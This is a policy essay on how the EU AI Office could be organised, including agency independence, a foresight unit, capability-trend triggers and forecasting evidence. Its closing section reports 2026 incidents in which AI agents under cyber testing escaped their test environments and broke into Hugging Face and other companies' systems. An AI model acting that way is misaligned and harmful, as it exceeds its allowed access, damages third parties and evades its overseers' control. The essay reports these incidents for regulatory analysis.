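Some of these problems would change if the AI Office were no longer part of the Commission. Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, examined whether an independent agency should enforce three EU digital laws. In March 2026 it recommended one for the Digital Services Act but not, for now, for the AI Act.

Bruegel's main concern is political pressure. The Commission enforces the rules but also negotiates trade agreements and industrial policy, and the United States has demanded concessions on digital regulation in return for lower tariffs. Bruegel illustrates the problem with a simple game in which the EU benefits from enforcing a rule against an American company but loses more than it gains if the US retaliates. If the threat is credible, the Commission does better by not enforcing. An independent agency can't give up enforcement to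 avoid retaliation, so threatening the Commission achieves nothing, and in the long run the US has no reason to retaliate.

The argument depends on the US accepting that the agency is beyond political reach. The US might retaliate anyway, to make EU lawmakers change the law or cut the agency's budget. Bruegel is also cautious in its survey of the evidence. Studies of energy, telecoms and financial regulators find that independence either improves results or makes no clear difference. In competition policy, the benefit disappears when an agency is independent only on paper. One study of competition authorities in 30 countries found that larger agencies also did better work, which supports the case for more staff wherever they are based.

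Bruegel is hesitant about an agency for the AI Act because the rules are still changing. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no provisions for general-purpose models, and the Commission proposed amending the Act before all of it applied. While the rules are changing, lawmakers need advice from people who know how enforcement works, and an agency would move those people out of the Commission.

The Commission also can't legally give an agency broad discretion over policy, under a doctrine dating back to a 1958 court judgment. Bruegel thinks this would be less of a problem for the AI Act, which mostly involves technical checks of products. That is true of checking documents, but deciding whether a developer has reduced a systemic risk far enough requires much more judgement, as Bruegel acknowledges. A developer facing a large fine would raise the doctrine in court.

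An agency would help with recruitment less than its supporters may hope, because EU agencies generally follow the same staff rules as the Commission, including the pay scales and the citizenship requirement. But agencies can offer some contract staff jobs without an end date, an advantage the Commission mentions in its notice for the legal post. An agency could also be based in a city with more AI researchers than Brussels, although member states usually compete to host new agencies and the chosen city could easily have few.

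Moving to a new agency would take years. AMLA will need about four years from its creation in June 2024 to become fully operational. The AI Act requires the Commission to assess in 2029 whether an agency is needed. If legislation then took a year or two and set-up took as long as AMLA's, the agency would be unlikely to be ready before about 2034. During the transition, experienced staff might leave rather than move, just as the number of models was growing.

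Novelli and colleagues prefer a hybrid, with some tasks in a Commission department and others in one or more agencies. For general-purpose models, a technical agency could run the tests and employ the specialists, while the Commission decided on orders and fines. This would protect the evaluators from some political pressure and leave policy expertise where lawmakers can use it. But engineers and lawyers would have to work even harder to understand each other, because they would be in separate organisations.

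## Setting up a foresight unit inside a regulator

Whether or not the AI Office becomes an agency, its managers must decide on posts, contracts and budgets well before they know which models they will have to examine. Staff who spend their days on current cases have little time to think about next year's. A foresight unit is a small group that anticipates developments and prepares decisions but handles no cases itself.

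### What case teams don't produce

A case team works on one model or one company. If the team finds that a model did unexpectedly well at breaking into a test network, it will describe this in its report on that model and move on to the next case. Nobody on the team has to ask whether most new models will pass the same test within a year, which would make the test useless.

A foresight unit could tell managers when the Office will need a harder test. It should also prepare options, because a warning alone gives managers nothing to decide on. For a new cyber risk, the unit could draft a request for information, list contractors able to run tests, and get a legal opinion on the limits of the Office's powers.

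The unit can also identify skills the Office will need before it needs them. For example, if several developers connect their models to automated biology laboratories, the Office will soon want someone who knows how those laboratories work. It could advertise the post while the first experiments are still crude, instead of waiting for a case that requires this expertise.

### Five methods

Horizon scanning is a regular search for early signs of change. Staff read research papers, incident reports, complaints and job adverts, group related signs, and rank them by how much they could matter. The result should be a short list with a suggested next step for each item, but the list often gets too long. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures identified, analysed and prioritised more than 100 possible benefits, risks and policy needs in its first year (OECD, 2025). An office with about 40 safety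 staff can't follow 100 topics, so it would have to pick perhaps ten and drop one whenever it adds another.

The AI Office has unusually good material to scan in developers' notifications and incident reports. It may also get more data on how people use models. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes how the Office discussed this on 17 July 2026 with companies that have signed the Code of Practice. The idea is that such data could add to what pre-release tests reveal.

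Tracking a trend requires repeating the same measurement over time. One common measure is the time horizon. Evaluators collect tasks, find out how long each takes a skilled person, and work out the length of task a model completes in, say, 80% of attempts. If the best model's horizon was one hour in January and four hours in September, it doubled twice in eight months, so the doubling time is four months.

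In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. The first estimate implies growth by a factor of 2.8 over one year and 8 over two, while the second implies factors of 5.9 and 34. A regulator that had used the first estimate to plan its cyber tests for 2027 would have needed to redo the plan within months.

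Trend tracking can fail because the trend changes, as the revision shows, or because the measure stops working. Once the best models complete almost every task in the set, evaluators need longer tasks to tell how much better the next model is.

Scenarios are useful where no trend line exists. Their inputs are a few large uncertainties, such as whether progress slows or whether governments cooperate, and the output is a small set of different but plausible futures. Officials then check how each of their plans would do in each future. In CFG's *AI Preparedness*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European non-profit, used five:

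- **Plateau:** progress slows and open-weight models spread.
- **Big AI:** a few companies dominate.
- **Arms Race:** competition between the US and China overrides safety.
- **Diplomacy:** an incident or strong evidence of danger leads governments to cooperate.
- **Takeoff:** AI systems fully automate their own research and development.

CFG started with more than 40 policy ideas. Its evaluators scored each for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance across the five future scenarios, and CFG kept 20. It also flagged an option as potentially controversial if at least three evaluators saw a serious downside in at least one scenario.

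The AI Office could test its staffing plan the same way. Plateau would bring more small developers and open-weight models, so the Office would need more desk reviewers. In Big AI, a dedicated team for each leading company would work well. In Arms Race, developers might resist giving access, and the Office would need more lawyers. An engineer who can build tests for AI agents would be useful in all five scenarios, so the Office could safely fill that post first.

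Scenarios go wrong when officials treat their favourite one as a prediction, or when the futures are described so loosely that every plan seems to work. The scores are also judgements, and different evaluators might have kept a different 20 options.

A probability forecast answers a narrower question, such as "Will a developer notify the Office of a model above 10^27 FLOP by 30 June 2027?" Several people give their own probability, explain their reasons and update it as news arrives. The combined figure can feed straight into a decision. Suppose that reserving a contractor's time costs €50,000, and that finding one in an emergency would cost €250,000 more. The reservation is worth its price if the chance of needing it is above:

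50,000 ÷ 250,000 = 20%

If the forecast is 35%, the Office should reserve the time, and even a rather inaccurate forecaster could get that decision right. The usual problem is that people prefer questions with a clear answer, which may have little to do with what managers must decide. A forecast of the largest training run's size is easy to check, but it does not help a manager decide whether to hire a biologist.

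Exercises let the people who would carry out a response rehearse it. The organisers need a realistic scenario, the real procedures and officials with the authority to decide. For example, they could announce at 5 p.m. on a Friday that a developer has released an open-weight model with dangerous hacking skills. The participants would have to find out who can approve interim measures, who calls the developer and whether anyone can test the model over the weekend.

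An exercise produces a list of faults to fix, such as a missing deputy or a form that needs three signatures. Running one with ten people for half a day takes only one person-week, plus preparation. Exercises are a waste of time if the organisers make the scenario too easy, or if nobody checks six months later that the faults have been fixed.

### From a finding to a decision

Reports about the future are easy to agree with and then ignore, so the unit can write down in advance what the Office will do if a particular thing happens. Each plan needs a question that managers care about, an indicator that helps answer it, and a trigger, which is the indicator value at which the response begins. It also needs a named person who must act and a date for checking whether the plan still makes sense.

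The table gives an example for cyber capability. All its values are invented.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the Office have enough cyber specialists when models can carry out month-long attacks alone? |
| Indicator | Length of cyber task that the best model completes in 80% of attempts, updated every three months |
| Trigger | 12 hours, on two separate sets of tasks |
| Owner | Head of the safety unit, with a named deputy |
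| Response | Order new tests within two weeks, start recruiting two specialists within a month, revise the guidance for developers within three months |
| Review date | Six months later, or as soon as the estimated doubling time changes by a quarter |

Suppose a new model reaches 13 hours on one set of tasks and 12 on the other. The head of the safety unit orders tests under the Office's existing contract on cyber offence, which avoids a new tender. The contractor checks whether the model can also attack a realistic network with active defenders, since success on separate tasks doesn't prove that it can. Meanwhile the Office searches its list of applicants for people with the right background.

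The guidance comes last because it should draw on the test results. If the contractor finds that the model does much better with a larger compute budget, the Office can tell developers to include runs with larger budgets in their own evaluations. If the model fails against active defenders, the Office might keep the guidance as it is and repeat the test on the next model.

Requiring two sets of tasks protects against one faulty or leaked test. It also delays the response if the second set takes long to run, so both sets need to be ready beforehand. The Commission would also have to set aside two posts, or the money for them, in the previous year's budget, because posts can't be created in response to a trigger unless the EU budget already includes them.

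The trigger should start only internal work at the Office. Automatically restricting a model because of a benchmark score would be unwise and probably unlawful, since the Commission needs evidence from an evaluation before it can order measures against a systemic risk. A false alarm that starts only internal work wastes little. If progress stalls after the Office has hired two cyber specialists, they can help with other evaluations.

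Europe has no agreed triggers of this kind for advanced AI, but researchers have begun to discuss them. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, ask when the EU should switch to faster decision-making. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. They mention three possible triggers:

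- models that work on their own through month-long tasks
- evidence of widespread disruption in the labour market
- credible demonstrations that somebody could misuse a model to cause a catastrophe

They offer these as examples for others to work out. The first is the easiest to measure. The second needs a numerical threshold and a data source before anyone could tell whether the EU has reached it, and official employment statistics arrive months late. The third depends on whom the Commission trusts to judge a demonstration, a question its scientific panel could answer.

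### Working out the lead time

The 12 hours in the example come from counting backwards. If hiring takes nine months and the capability doubles every four, then by the recruit's first day it has grown by:

2^(9 ÷ 4) ≈ 4.8

A model that could complete a 12-hour task when the Office opened the post has by then given way to one that completes a 57-hour task. If the recruit needs another six months to become useful, the total lead time is 15 months and the growth is:

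2^(15 ÷ 4) ≈ 13.5

A working month is about 160 hours. To have the specialists ready for month-long attacks, the Office must therefore start recruiting at 160 ÷ 13.5, or about 12 hours. In general:

trigger = level to prepare for ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

The next table repeats the calculation for AISI's two estimates.

| Doubling time | Growth in 9 months | Growth in 15 months | Trigger for a level of 160 hours |
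|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.2-fold | 3.7-fold | 44 hours |
| 4.7 months | 3.8-fold | 9.1-fold | 18 hours |
| 4 months | 4.8-fold | 13.5-fold | 12 hours |

If an office set its trigger at 44 hours and then found that the doubling time was 4.7 months, it would have less than nine months between the trigger and month-long attacks. Its recruits would start work at about the time those attacks became possible, and would still need six months to learn the job. The example therefore calls for an early review when the doubling time changes.

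Errors in the measurement itself matter less. If the Office measures a horizon of 12 hours when the true horizon is 24, the capability is one doubling ahead, and the Office has four months less than the formula assumes. Measuring only every three months can reduce that time by up to three more months. A cautious manager would add a few months to the lead time to cover both.

A trigger set at month-long tasks, like the first example from Negele and colleagues, could work for emergency decisions that take days, but it would come 15 months too late for recruitment. One indicator may therefore need several triggers, with the earliest set for the response that takes longest.

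The Office can also shorten the lead time by getting posts approved in advance and keeping a list of candidates it has already interviewed. It might then hire in four months, which would cut the lead time to ten months and raise the trigger to about 28 hours. This would let the Office wait for better evidence before spending money. If the best model is already past the trigger, the Office should start recruiting at once and use contractors until the new staff arrive.

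The formula assumes that growth continues at the same pace, and a few months of faster or slower progress can make it inaccurate. It also treats the time horizon as a measure of danger. But an attack that would take an expert 160 hours may fail against a hospital that has updated its software, while a much shorter one may succeed against a hospital that hasn't.

### Who does this work at the AI Office

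The AI Office has a legal duty to look ahead. The European Commission's 2024 decision establishing the Office requires it to monitor unforeseen risks from general-purpose models as they emerge, including by responding to alerts from the scientific panel. A separate clause requires it to monitor how AI markets and technologies evolve. The decision assigns both tasks to the Office as a whole and does not require a special team.

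The European AI Office doesn't seem to have a foresight unit. None of its six units has foresight in its name, and people with other duties seem to do the work. According to European Commission minutes, the safety team briefed member states on recent technical developments in March 2025. The same unit also prepared enforcement of the new rules and published the Code of Practice, according to tportal. A few of its staff may specialise in foresight without a separate title, but there is no public evidence that they have time set aside for it.

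In November 2026 the Office presented a stocktake of AI developments to two advisory bodies, the Advisory Forum and the AI Board. Companies and civil society groups advise the Commission through the Forum. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* lists the topics covered there as AI capabilities, incidents, use in industry and the automation of AI research and development. Two days later the member states' representatives on the AI Board discussed the latest technological developments, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). Uuk also calls this item a technological stocktaking.

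Automated research was a good topic because doubling times could shorten if AI systems take over more of the work of improving AI, and every trigger based on the old trend would then come too late. Incidents were an obvious choice after AI systems escaped from test environments over the summer.

The Commission has published the topics but not the findings, and it has announced no indicators or triggers to go with them. To turn a stocktake of the present into foresight, the Office would have to say what it expects by the next one and what it will do if it is wrong. Uuk reports that the Board's next meeting will probably be in early March, about three and a half months after the last. A capability that doubles every four months would grow by a factor of 1.8 in that time.

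The scientific panel also contributes. It helped write the latest questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. On 23 November the panel discussed its first work, on evaluations and on the same five risks that the Office's contractors cover. Those are sensible priorities, but somebody must also look outside the list to fulfil the duty to watch for *unforeseen* risks. Panel members can do this by proposing further topics, as the Commission has invited them to.

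### Arrangements elsewhere

The Commission already employs foresight specialists at the Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service. They scan for early signs of change, build scenarios and help other departments use the results. The AI Office could borrow their methods immediately, without hiring anyone who knows how to run a scenario workshop. But they serve the whole Commission on subjects from farming to defence, which is different work from tracking the cyber capabilities of new models every month.

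AISI is closer to what the AI Office needs. Besides publishing trend reports, it has a strategic awareness team. According to Negele and colleagues, the team studies the main uncertainties about where AI is heading, follows indicators and warning signals, and writes briefings for government decision-makers. The team can use test results from colleagues at AISI, often on models that developers have not yet released.

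Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which includes AISI, also has a central AI risk function. This team tracks AI risks across government and the economy, including many that AISI doesn't test for, such as harm from the way a public service uses an AI system. Splitting the work lets AISI concentrate on advanced models, but somebody has to combine the two teams' findings, or both could miss a risk that starts in a model and spreads through the economy.

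Negele and colleagues cite an unnamed government source's estimate that at least 300 full-time staff in AISI and its department work on strategic awareness and AI policy. That figure includes policy officials and probably most of AISI's own staff, so it can't be used to estimate the size of a foresight unit.

In Singapore, by contrast, the Centre for Strategic Futures, founded in 2009, works in the Prime Minister's Office and covers all areas of policy. It scans for emerging issues, takes part in national scenario planning and trains officials from other departments in foresight methods. Its closeness to the head of government makes it easier to get ministers' attention. Similar training could also help the AI Office, since a case officer who knows what the foresight staff are looking for is more likely to tell them about an odd test result. However, a general centre would depend on specialists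 elsewhere for technical questions about AI.

### Proposals for Europe

Negele and colleagues conclude that the AI Office is too small to keep the EU institutions informed about advanced AI, let alone the 27 national governments. They ask whether the Office should build a function like AISI's strategic awareness team, but leave the question to a further study. They do recommend that the Commission's president order an "AGI Preparedness Report".

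A politically senior and technically credible author would lead the report, with a small team and the freedom to reach unwelcome conclusions. The team would have six months and would specify who should act on each recommendation and by when. The model is Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, for which the Commission provided 11 expert staff. The EU's yearly Strategic Foresight Report, by contrast, looks 10 to 20 years ahead across many subjects and usually doesn't specify who should act or when.

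They argue that a report should come before large decisions because mistakes would be expensive, the subject affects almost every area of policy, and technical details matter. If the EU spent hundreds of billions of euros on data centres and the technology then changed, it might not get a second chance. They also acknowledge the objection that, a year after Draghi's report, the EU had fully implemented only 43 of its 383 recommendations.

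The report could settle who is responsible for what, and its author could get access to heads of government, which no AI Office official has. It could not replace a standing unit, because someone would have to keep the figures current after publication. A capability that doubles every four months grows 2.8-fold during six months of writing. The Commission could order the report and set up a two-person unit in the same month, since neither depends on the other.

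CFG's 20 options don't include a foresight unit by name. CFG considers hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay one of the six most urgent, because all the others need technical knowledge inside government. CFG contributed authors to the paper by Negele and colleagues, and its report builds on that paper, so the two did not reach the same recommendation independently.

Negele and colleagues believe that a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle than a lack of talent. That is doubtful for frontier model testing, because very few people do that work, but more convincing for foresight. A statistician or a good policy analyst can track indicators and run exercises if one or two colleagues can tell them whether a test result means anything.

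### Choices in designing the unit

**Separate or embedded**

Foresight staff who sit in the safety unit hear about strange results informally and understand what evaluators can realistically do. However, they are also the first people a manager will reassign to evaluations when a model arrives at short notice. A separate unit protects their time, but it may end up writing for other foresight specialists.

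A compromise is to attach a small team to the Office's lead scientific adviser, who already works outside the six units. One evaluator at a time could join the team for six months and then return to casework. The head of the Office could still call on the team in an emergency, for a fixed number of weeks a year.

**Size**

Assigning staff to the foresight unit leaves fewer people to evaluate models. With 18 people on casework, the safety unit could complete about 11 full evaluations a year. Moving four of them into foresight would reduce that to about eight, while moving two would reduce it to between nine and ten. Two is therefore a reasonable start, with perhaps two more once the Commission fills the posts it has planned for 2027.

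A two-person unit has 84 productive person-weeks a year. If it spends one person-week per quarter updating each of ten indicators, the updates take 40 person-weeks. Scanning might take another 10, two exercises 12 in total, and one scenario study 12. That leaves 10 for preparing options, which is too little because the options are the part of the work that managers will use. Following five indicators instead of ten would free 20 more.

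**Access to confidential information**

The team could learn about a very large training run from a developer's notification months before the public hears of it. The team would also benefit from unpublished incident reports and test results. But foresight staff talk to many outsiders, and even a question can reveal confidential information. If they suddenly asked five forecasters about models that operate laboratory equipment, a competitor could guess what one developer was working on.

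The team could keep public and confidential files separately. It would use the public data for workshops and forecasts, and a few members would then compare the results with the confidential records. Lawyers should check the purposes for which the Office collected each document, since a request for information has to state its purpose. The Office could list monitoring new risks as a purpose in future requests where the law allows it.

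Some information will stay out of the AI Office's reach because, as Negele and colleagues point out, it has no mandate for defence and national security, which remain with the member states. Intelligence services may know that criminals are using a model in attacks long before any developer reports it. France's evaluation institute, INESIA, has a security mandate and could pass on a warning without revealing its source. The Office would need to set up agreements in advance with INESIA and similar bodies in other countries.

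**Publication**

Publishing the indicators would let outside researchers find mistakes in them. AISI's change from 8 to 4.7 months was useful to others because both figures were public. Regular publication would also make it embarrassing for the Commission to ignore a visible trend.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model on them, and one that knew the exact trigger could make its model score just below it. The Office could publish each indicator's past values and the general response it has planned, but keep the tasks and the exact trigger secret. After replacing a trigger, it could publish the old one so that outsiders can judge whether the value was sensible.

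**Distance from daily politics**

The Commission also promotes AI and negotiates trade agreements, so a forecast that a popular European model will soon be dangerous could be unwelcome in several departments. Negele and colleagues want whoever writes their proposed report to answer directly to the Commission's president and to be protected from political and industry pressure.

A permanent team can't have quite that much freedom, because it needs managers who trust it and use its work. But it would help to let the team choose a third of its topics itself. Managers could reject a proposed response but not edit the finding, and they would have to explain any rejection in writing within a month. The scientific panel could read the findings and replies once a year, which would make it harder to suppress a warning without anyone outside the Commission knowing.

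## Whether foresight units help regulators anticipate problems

A foresight unit is worth its cost only if its staff predict better than managers would on their own, managers use the predictions, and the resulting decisions are better. Evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the others, because managers can ignore an accurate forecast or act on a poor one.

Researchers have run randomised experiments on ways to improve predictions. The evidence on how foresight is used consists mostly of interviews and the histories of a few institutions. There is almost no evidence on whether it improves decisions, and nobody seems to have compared regulators that have a foresight unit with similar regulators that don't.

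The closest comparison is between companies. In *Corporate Foresight and Its Impact on Firm Performance* (2018), Rohrbeck and Kum rated how well large firms' foresight work matched their needs in 2008, then looked at the firms' results in 2015. Firms whose foresight had matched their needs were 33% more profitable than the average. But good management may explain both the foresight and the profits, and profit can't be used to measure a regulator's performance.

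### What makes forecasts more accurate

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that on average they did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

He then looked for ways to improve forecasts. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which teams of researchers forecast hundreds of world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to different ways of working.

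Forecasters in such tournaments usually get a Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) found that a short training course in probability made forecasts more accurate, and that people working in teams did better than people working alone. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) found that about an hour's training improved accuracy by 6 to 11% in each of the tournament's four years. The project also placed the most accurate 2% of its forecasters in teams of their own. These "superforecasters" kept their lead the next year, so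 they hadn't just been lucky.

A small office could copy all of this cheaply, with an hour of training for each person, a group that shares its reasoning, and a record of who has been right. However, the tournament's volunteers had no manager who might dislike their answers. Most of the questions also had an answer within about a year, and accuracy falls over longer periods, so the results support using forecasts to plan next year's evaluations much more than to plan a seven-year budget.

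### How well people have forecast AI

AI has been difficult even for good forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit whose chief scientist is Tetlock, ran a tournament on long-term risks, including AI and pandemics, with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had an answer. The institute's report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

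The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI progress on three standard benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The superforecasters gave an AI system about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it about 9%. Two companies' models reached that standard in July 2025.

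The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a large panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In late 2025 it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

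A reader cautioned in a comment below the institute's post that the score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of them about once in 20 attempts, and when several companies test models, the chance of at least one lucky result is higher. The experts were clearly wrong about the score, but less wrong than it seems about the models' underlying ability.

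A forecast from spring 2026 is more useful to a regulator because it concerns the time horizon, the measure of task length that a cyber trigger could use. The survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* opened on 20 April, when METR's best recorded 80% horizon on software tasks was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

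Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about 8.4 months means doubling roughly every seven months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) puts the doubling time of the same measure at 4.2 months, which would give 6 hours by December. The median expert seems to have relied on an older, slower trend, which helps explain the error. If the Office had used the slower trend in the hiring example for cyber specialists, its recruits would have been ready about six months late.

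The experts' longer forecast was even slower, with a 50% chance of an 8-hour horizon by 2030, although their own seven-month doubling time would reach that horizon in autumn 2027. Some may have expected progress to slow, and medians from separate questions don't have to agree. A regulator should ask about such a difference before using either figure.

Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of change, particularly how soon people will use a technology, so expecting faster progress than the experts do won't reliably correct their errors. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists and have too few of them. A foresight unit should therefore forecast what models can do separately from how people will use them.

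Some predictions are too vague to score. In 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told a conference on the EU budget that AI would approach human reasoning the following year. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it had expected this around 2050. Negele and colleagues quote her remark as a sign of how much expectations have changed. But she named no test for her prediction, so nobody can say whether it was right.

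AI models could eventually make some of these forecasts. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench compares AI models with superforecasters and the public on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that superforecasters are ahead on every type of question, though the company sells their forecasts and most of the questions haven't been resolved. A two-person unit could use an AI model for routine first estimates and have people check the important ones. It would need to be careful with questions about the developer of the model it used.

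### Whether governments use foresight

The best-known attempt to give lawmakers technical foresight was the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress created it in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies, and it produced some 750 reports. In its last years it had about 140 permanent staff and cost around $20 million a year. Its board was split equally between the two parties. It usually described options and left the choice to Congress.

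Some of the Office of Technology Assessment's (OTA) work seems to have affected decisions. In 1983 the OTA reviewed research on lie detectors and found little evidence that they were valid for screening employees. Five years later, Congress banned most private employers from using them, though the law had other supporters too. The OTA's supporters also credited its advice on a purchase of government computers with saving more than $300 million, well over ten times its annual budget, but they were defending an agency under threat and had reason to choose a high estimate.

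In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Critics complained that its reports took too long, often a year or two, and duplicated work by others. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), Bruce Bimber argues that the OTA stayed neutral because it had to serve both parties. Neutrality made its reports more credible, but it probably also meant that few politicians would lose much if the OTA closed.

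The Republican majority in Congress that closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 also cut the staff of House committees by about a third. If technology laws were worse after 1995 than before, the comparison couldn't show which of the two cuts was responsible.

The UK's Regulatory Horizons Council is closer to a foresight unit for regulators. It is an independent committee that advises on the regulatory changes needed to introduce new technologies quickly and safely (UK government, *Regulatory Horizons Council*). It became part of the Regulatory Innovation Office in October 2025.

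The government accepted almost everything the council recommended on medical devices. It accepted all 11 recommendations in a general report, according to *UK Government signals further commitment to reform of medical device regulation* (Trust). A second report, on AI used as a medical device, made 15 recommendations. *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (HTN, 2025) reports that the government accepted all of them, while *DHSC accepts proposals on regulation of AI in medical devices* (Say, 2025) reports that it accepted most, and the majority fully. The two may count partial support differently. There doesn't seem to be a published total for all of the council's reports.

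The government was slow to accept the council's advice, though. The council published its report on AI devices on 30 November 2022, and ministers welcomed the proposals at the time, according to Research Professional News' *Independent government advisory committee identifies gaps in regulation of AI*. The UK government's full response, *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025), came out on 10 March 2025, more than 27 months later. A capability that doubles every 4.7 months would have grown about fiftyfold in that time. Medical devices change more slowly than frontier models, but a similar wait would make most advice to the AI Office useless.

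An accepted recommendation may also have changed nothing. In 2021 the council advised the government to keep fusion power plants out of the licensing system for nuclear power stations, and Parliament put this into law in 2023. But regulators already treated Britain's experimental fusion reactor that way, so the council may mostly have confirmed existing practice. Its advice could still have been valuable, since investors want to know that a rule will last.

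The *RHC Charter* requires the Regulatory Horizons Council to monitor how the government carries out the Council's recommendations and to evaluate their impact. The Council's evaluation of its first four projects used interviews and workshops, and led to nine actions for improving its work (Regulatory Horizons Council, 2022). Interviews can reveal that a report came too late or that officials didn't understand it, but they are a poor way to find out what would have happened without the report, especially when the organisation is evaluating itself.

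Evaluations of broader foresight programmes have the same weakness. In 2006, researchers at the University of Manchester reviewed the British government's Foresight programme, largely by asking people who had taken part or used its results. They concluded that it had informed several policies. That is reasonable evidence that officials read the reports, but it doesn't show that the policies were better.

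### What the Commission could have known in 2021

The AI Act that the Commission proposed on 21 April 2021 included no rules for general-purpose models. It sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, such as selecting job applicants or controlling a power grid, but a model that can write advertisements, answer legal questions and produce computer code has no single intended purpose.

Such models already existed. OpenAI had published GPT-3 in May 2020 and begun selling access to it within weeks. In March 2021 the company said more than 300 applications were using it. Without predicting ChatGPT, an official could have asked who would be responsible if a fault in the model caused one of those applications to fail.

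Predicting how capable the models would become was much harder. Negele and colleagues recall that GPT-3 couldn't follow instructions properly, handled only text, and struggled to write rhymes or multiply three-digit numbers. An official who tried it in 2020 could reasonably have doubted that it needed special rules.

The trend in training compute was a better guide. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the 10^25 threshold the EU later chose. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 4 to 5 times a year, a frontier model would reach that threshold in a little over two years, in the second half of 2022. GPT-4, released in March 2023, exceeded it. Epoch published its growth rate later, but OpenAI had estimated even faster growth in 2018. Officials could therefore have foreseen much larger models, but not what those models would be able to do.

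Member states noticed the omission quickly. In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, the Council's presidency added an article on general-purpose AI. But the article largely exempted the developers of these models and put the duties on companies that used them for a regulated purpose. The Council chose stricter rules in December 2022, Parliament proposed its own in June 2023, and the two agreed on the present system in December 2023.

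A foresight unit could probably have raised the question a year or so earlier. Whether that would have led to better rules is doubtful, because the first answer from people who did see the problem was nearly the opposite of the final law. The Commission already had foresight specialists at its Joint Research Centre, and the omission still happened, although nobody outside the Commission seems to know whether the drafters consulted them about this.

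### The Hugging Face breach and the testing exemption

In July 2026 the Commission was weeks from gaining its enforcement powers. On 9 July, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, an OpenAI agent was taking a test of its ability to exploit software flaws. It found an unknown flaw in a server that supplied software to the test environment and used it to reach the open internet. From there it broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for information that would help it with the test. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions.

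Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. The cause was more ordinary than at OpenAI. Somebody had misconfigured the test environments, and the models got in through weak passwords or services that required no password. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google reported in September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a test.

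All of these incidents happened during tests, so the Act's testing exemption made it unclear whether the Office could act on them. Hardwareluxx points out that testing in real-world conditions isn't exempt, but the Act defines this as temporarily testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which describes a planned trial much better than an accidental escape. The exemption also covers only tests before release, so the answer could differ for a model already on sale.

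Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, argue that the present rules don't apply during testing, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* The Commission still reads the rules more broadly, as applying once an escaped model affects the EU market. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and was pressing for more information in October, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI must remain under human direction*. By then the Commission hadn't found that either company had broken the Act.

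Researchers had warned of the underlying danger well in advance. In January 2025 Lawrence Chan of METR published *AI Models Can Be Dangerous before Public Deployment*, and in April Charlotte Stix and colleagues published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, about governing models that companies use internally.

The legal question was also public. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, examines whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally, and calls this an open question. He analyses the exemptions for scientific research and for testing before release. He also points out that a California law, SB 53, requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, so lawmakers elsewhere had already dealt with part of the problem.

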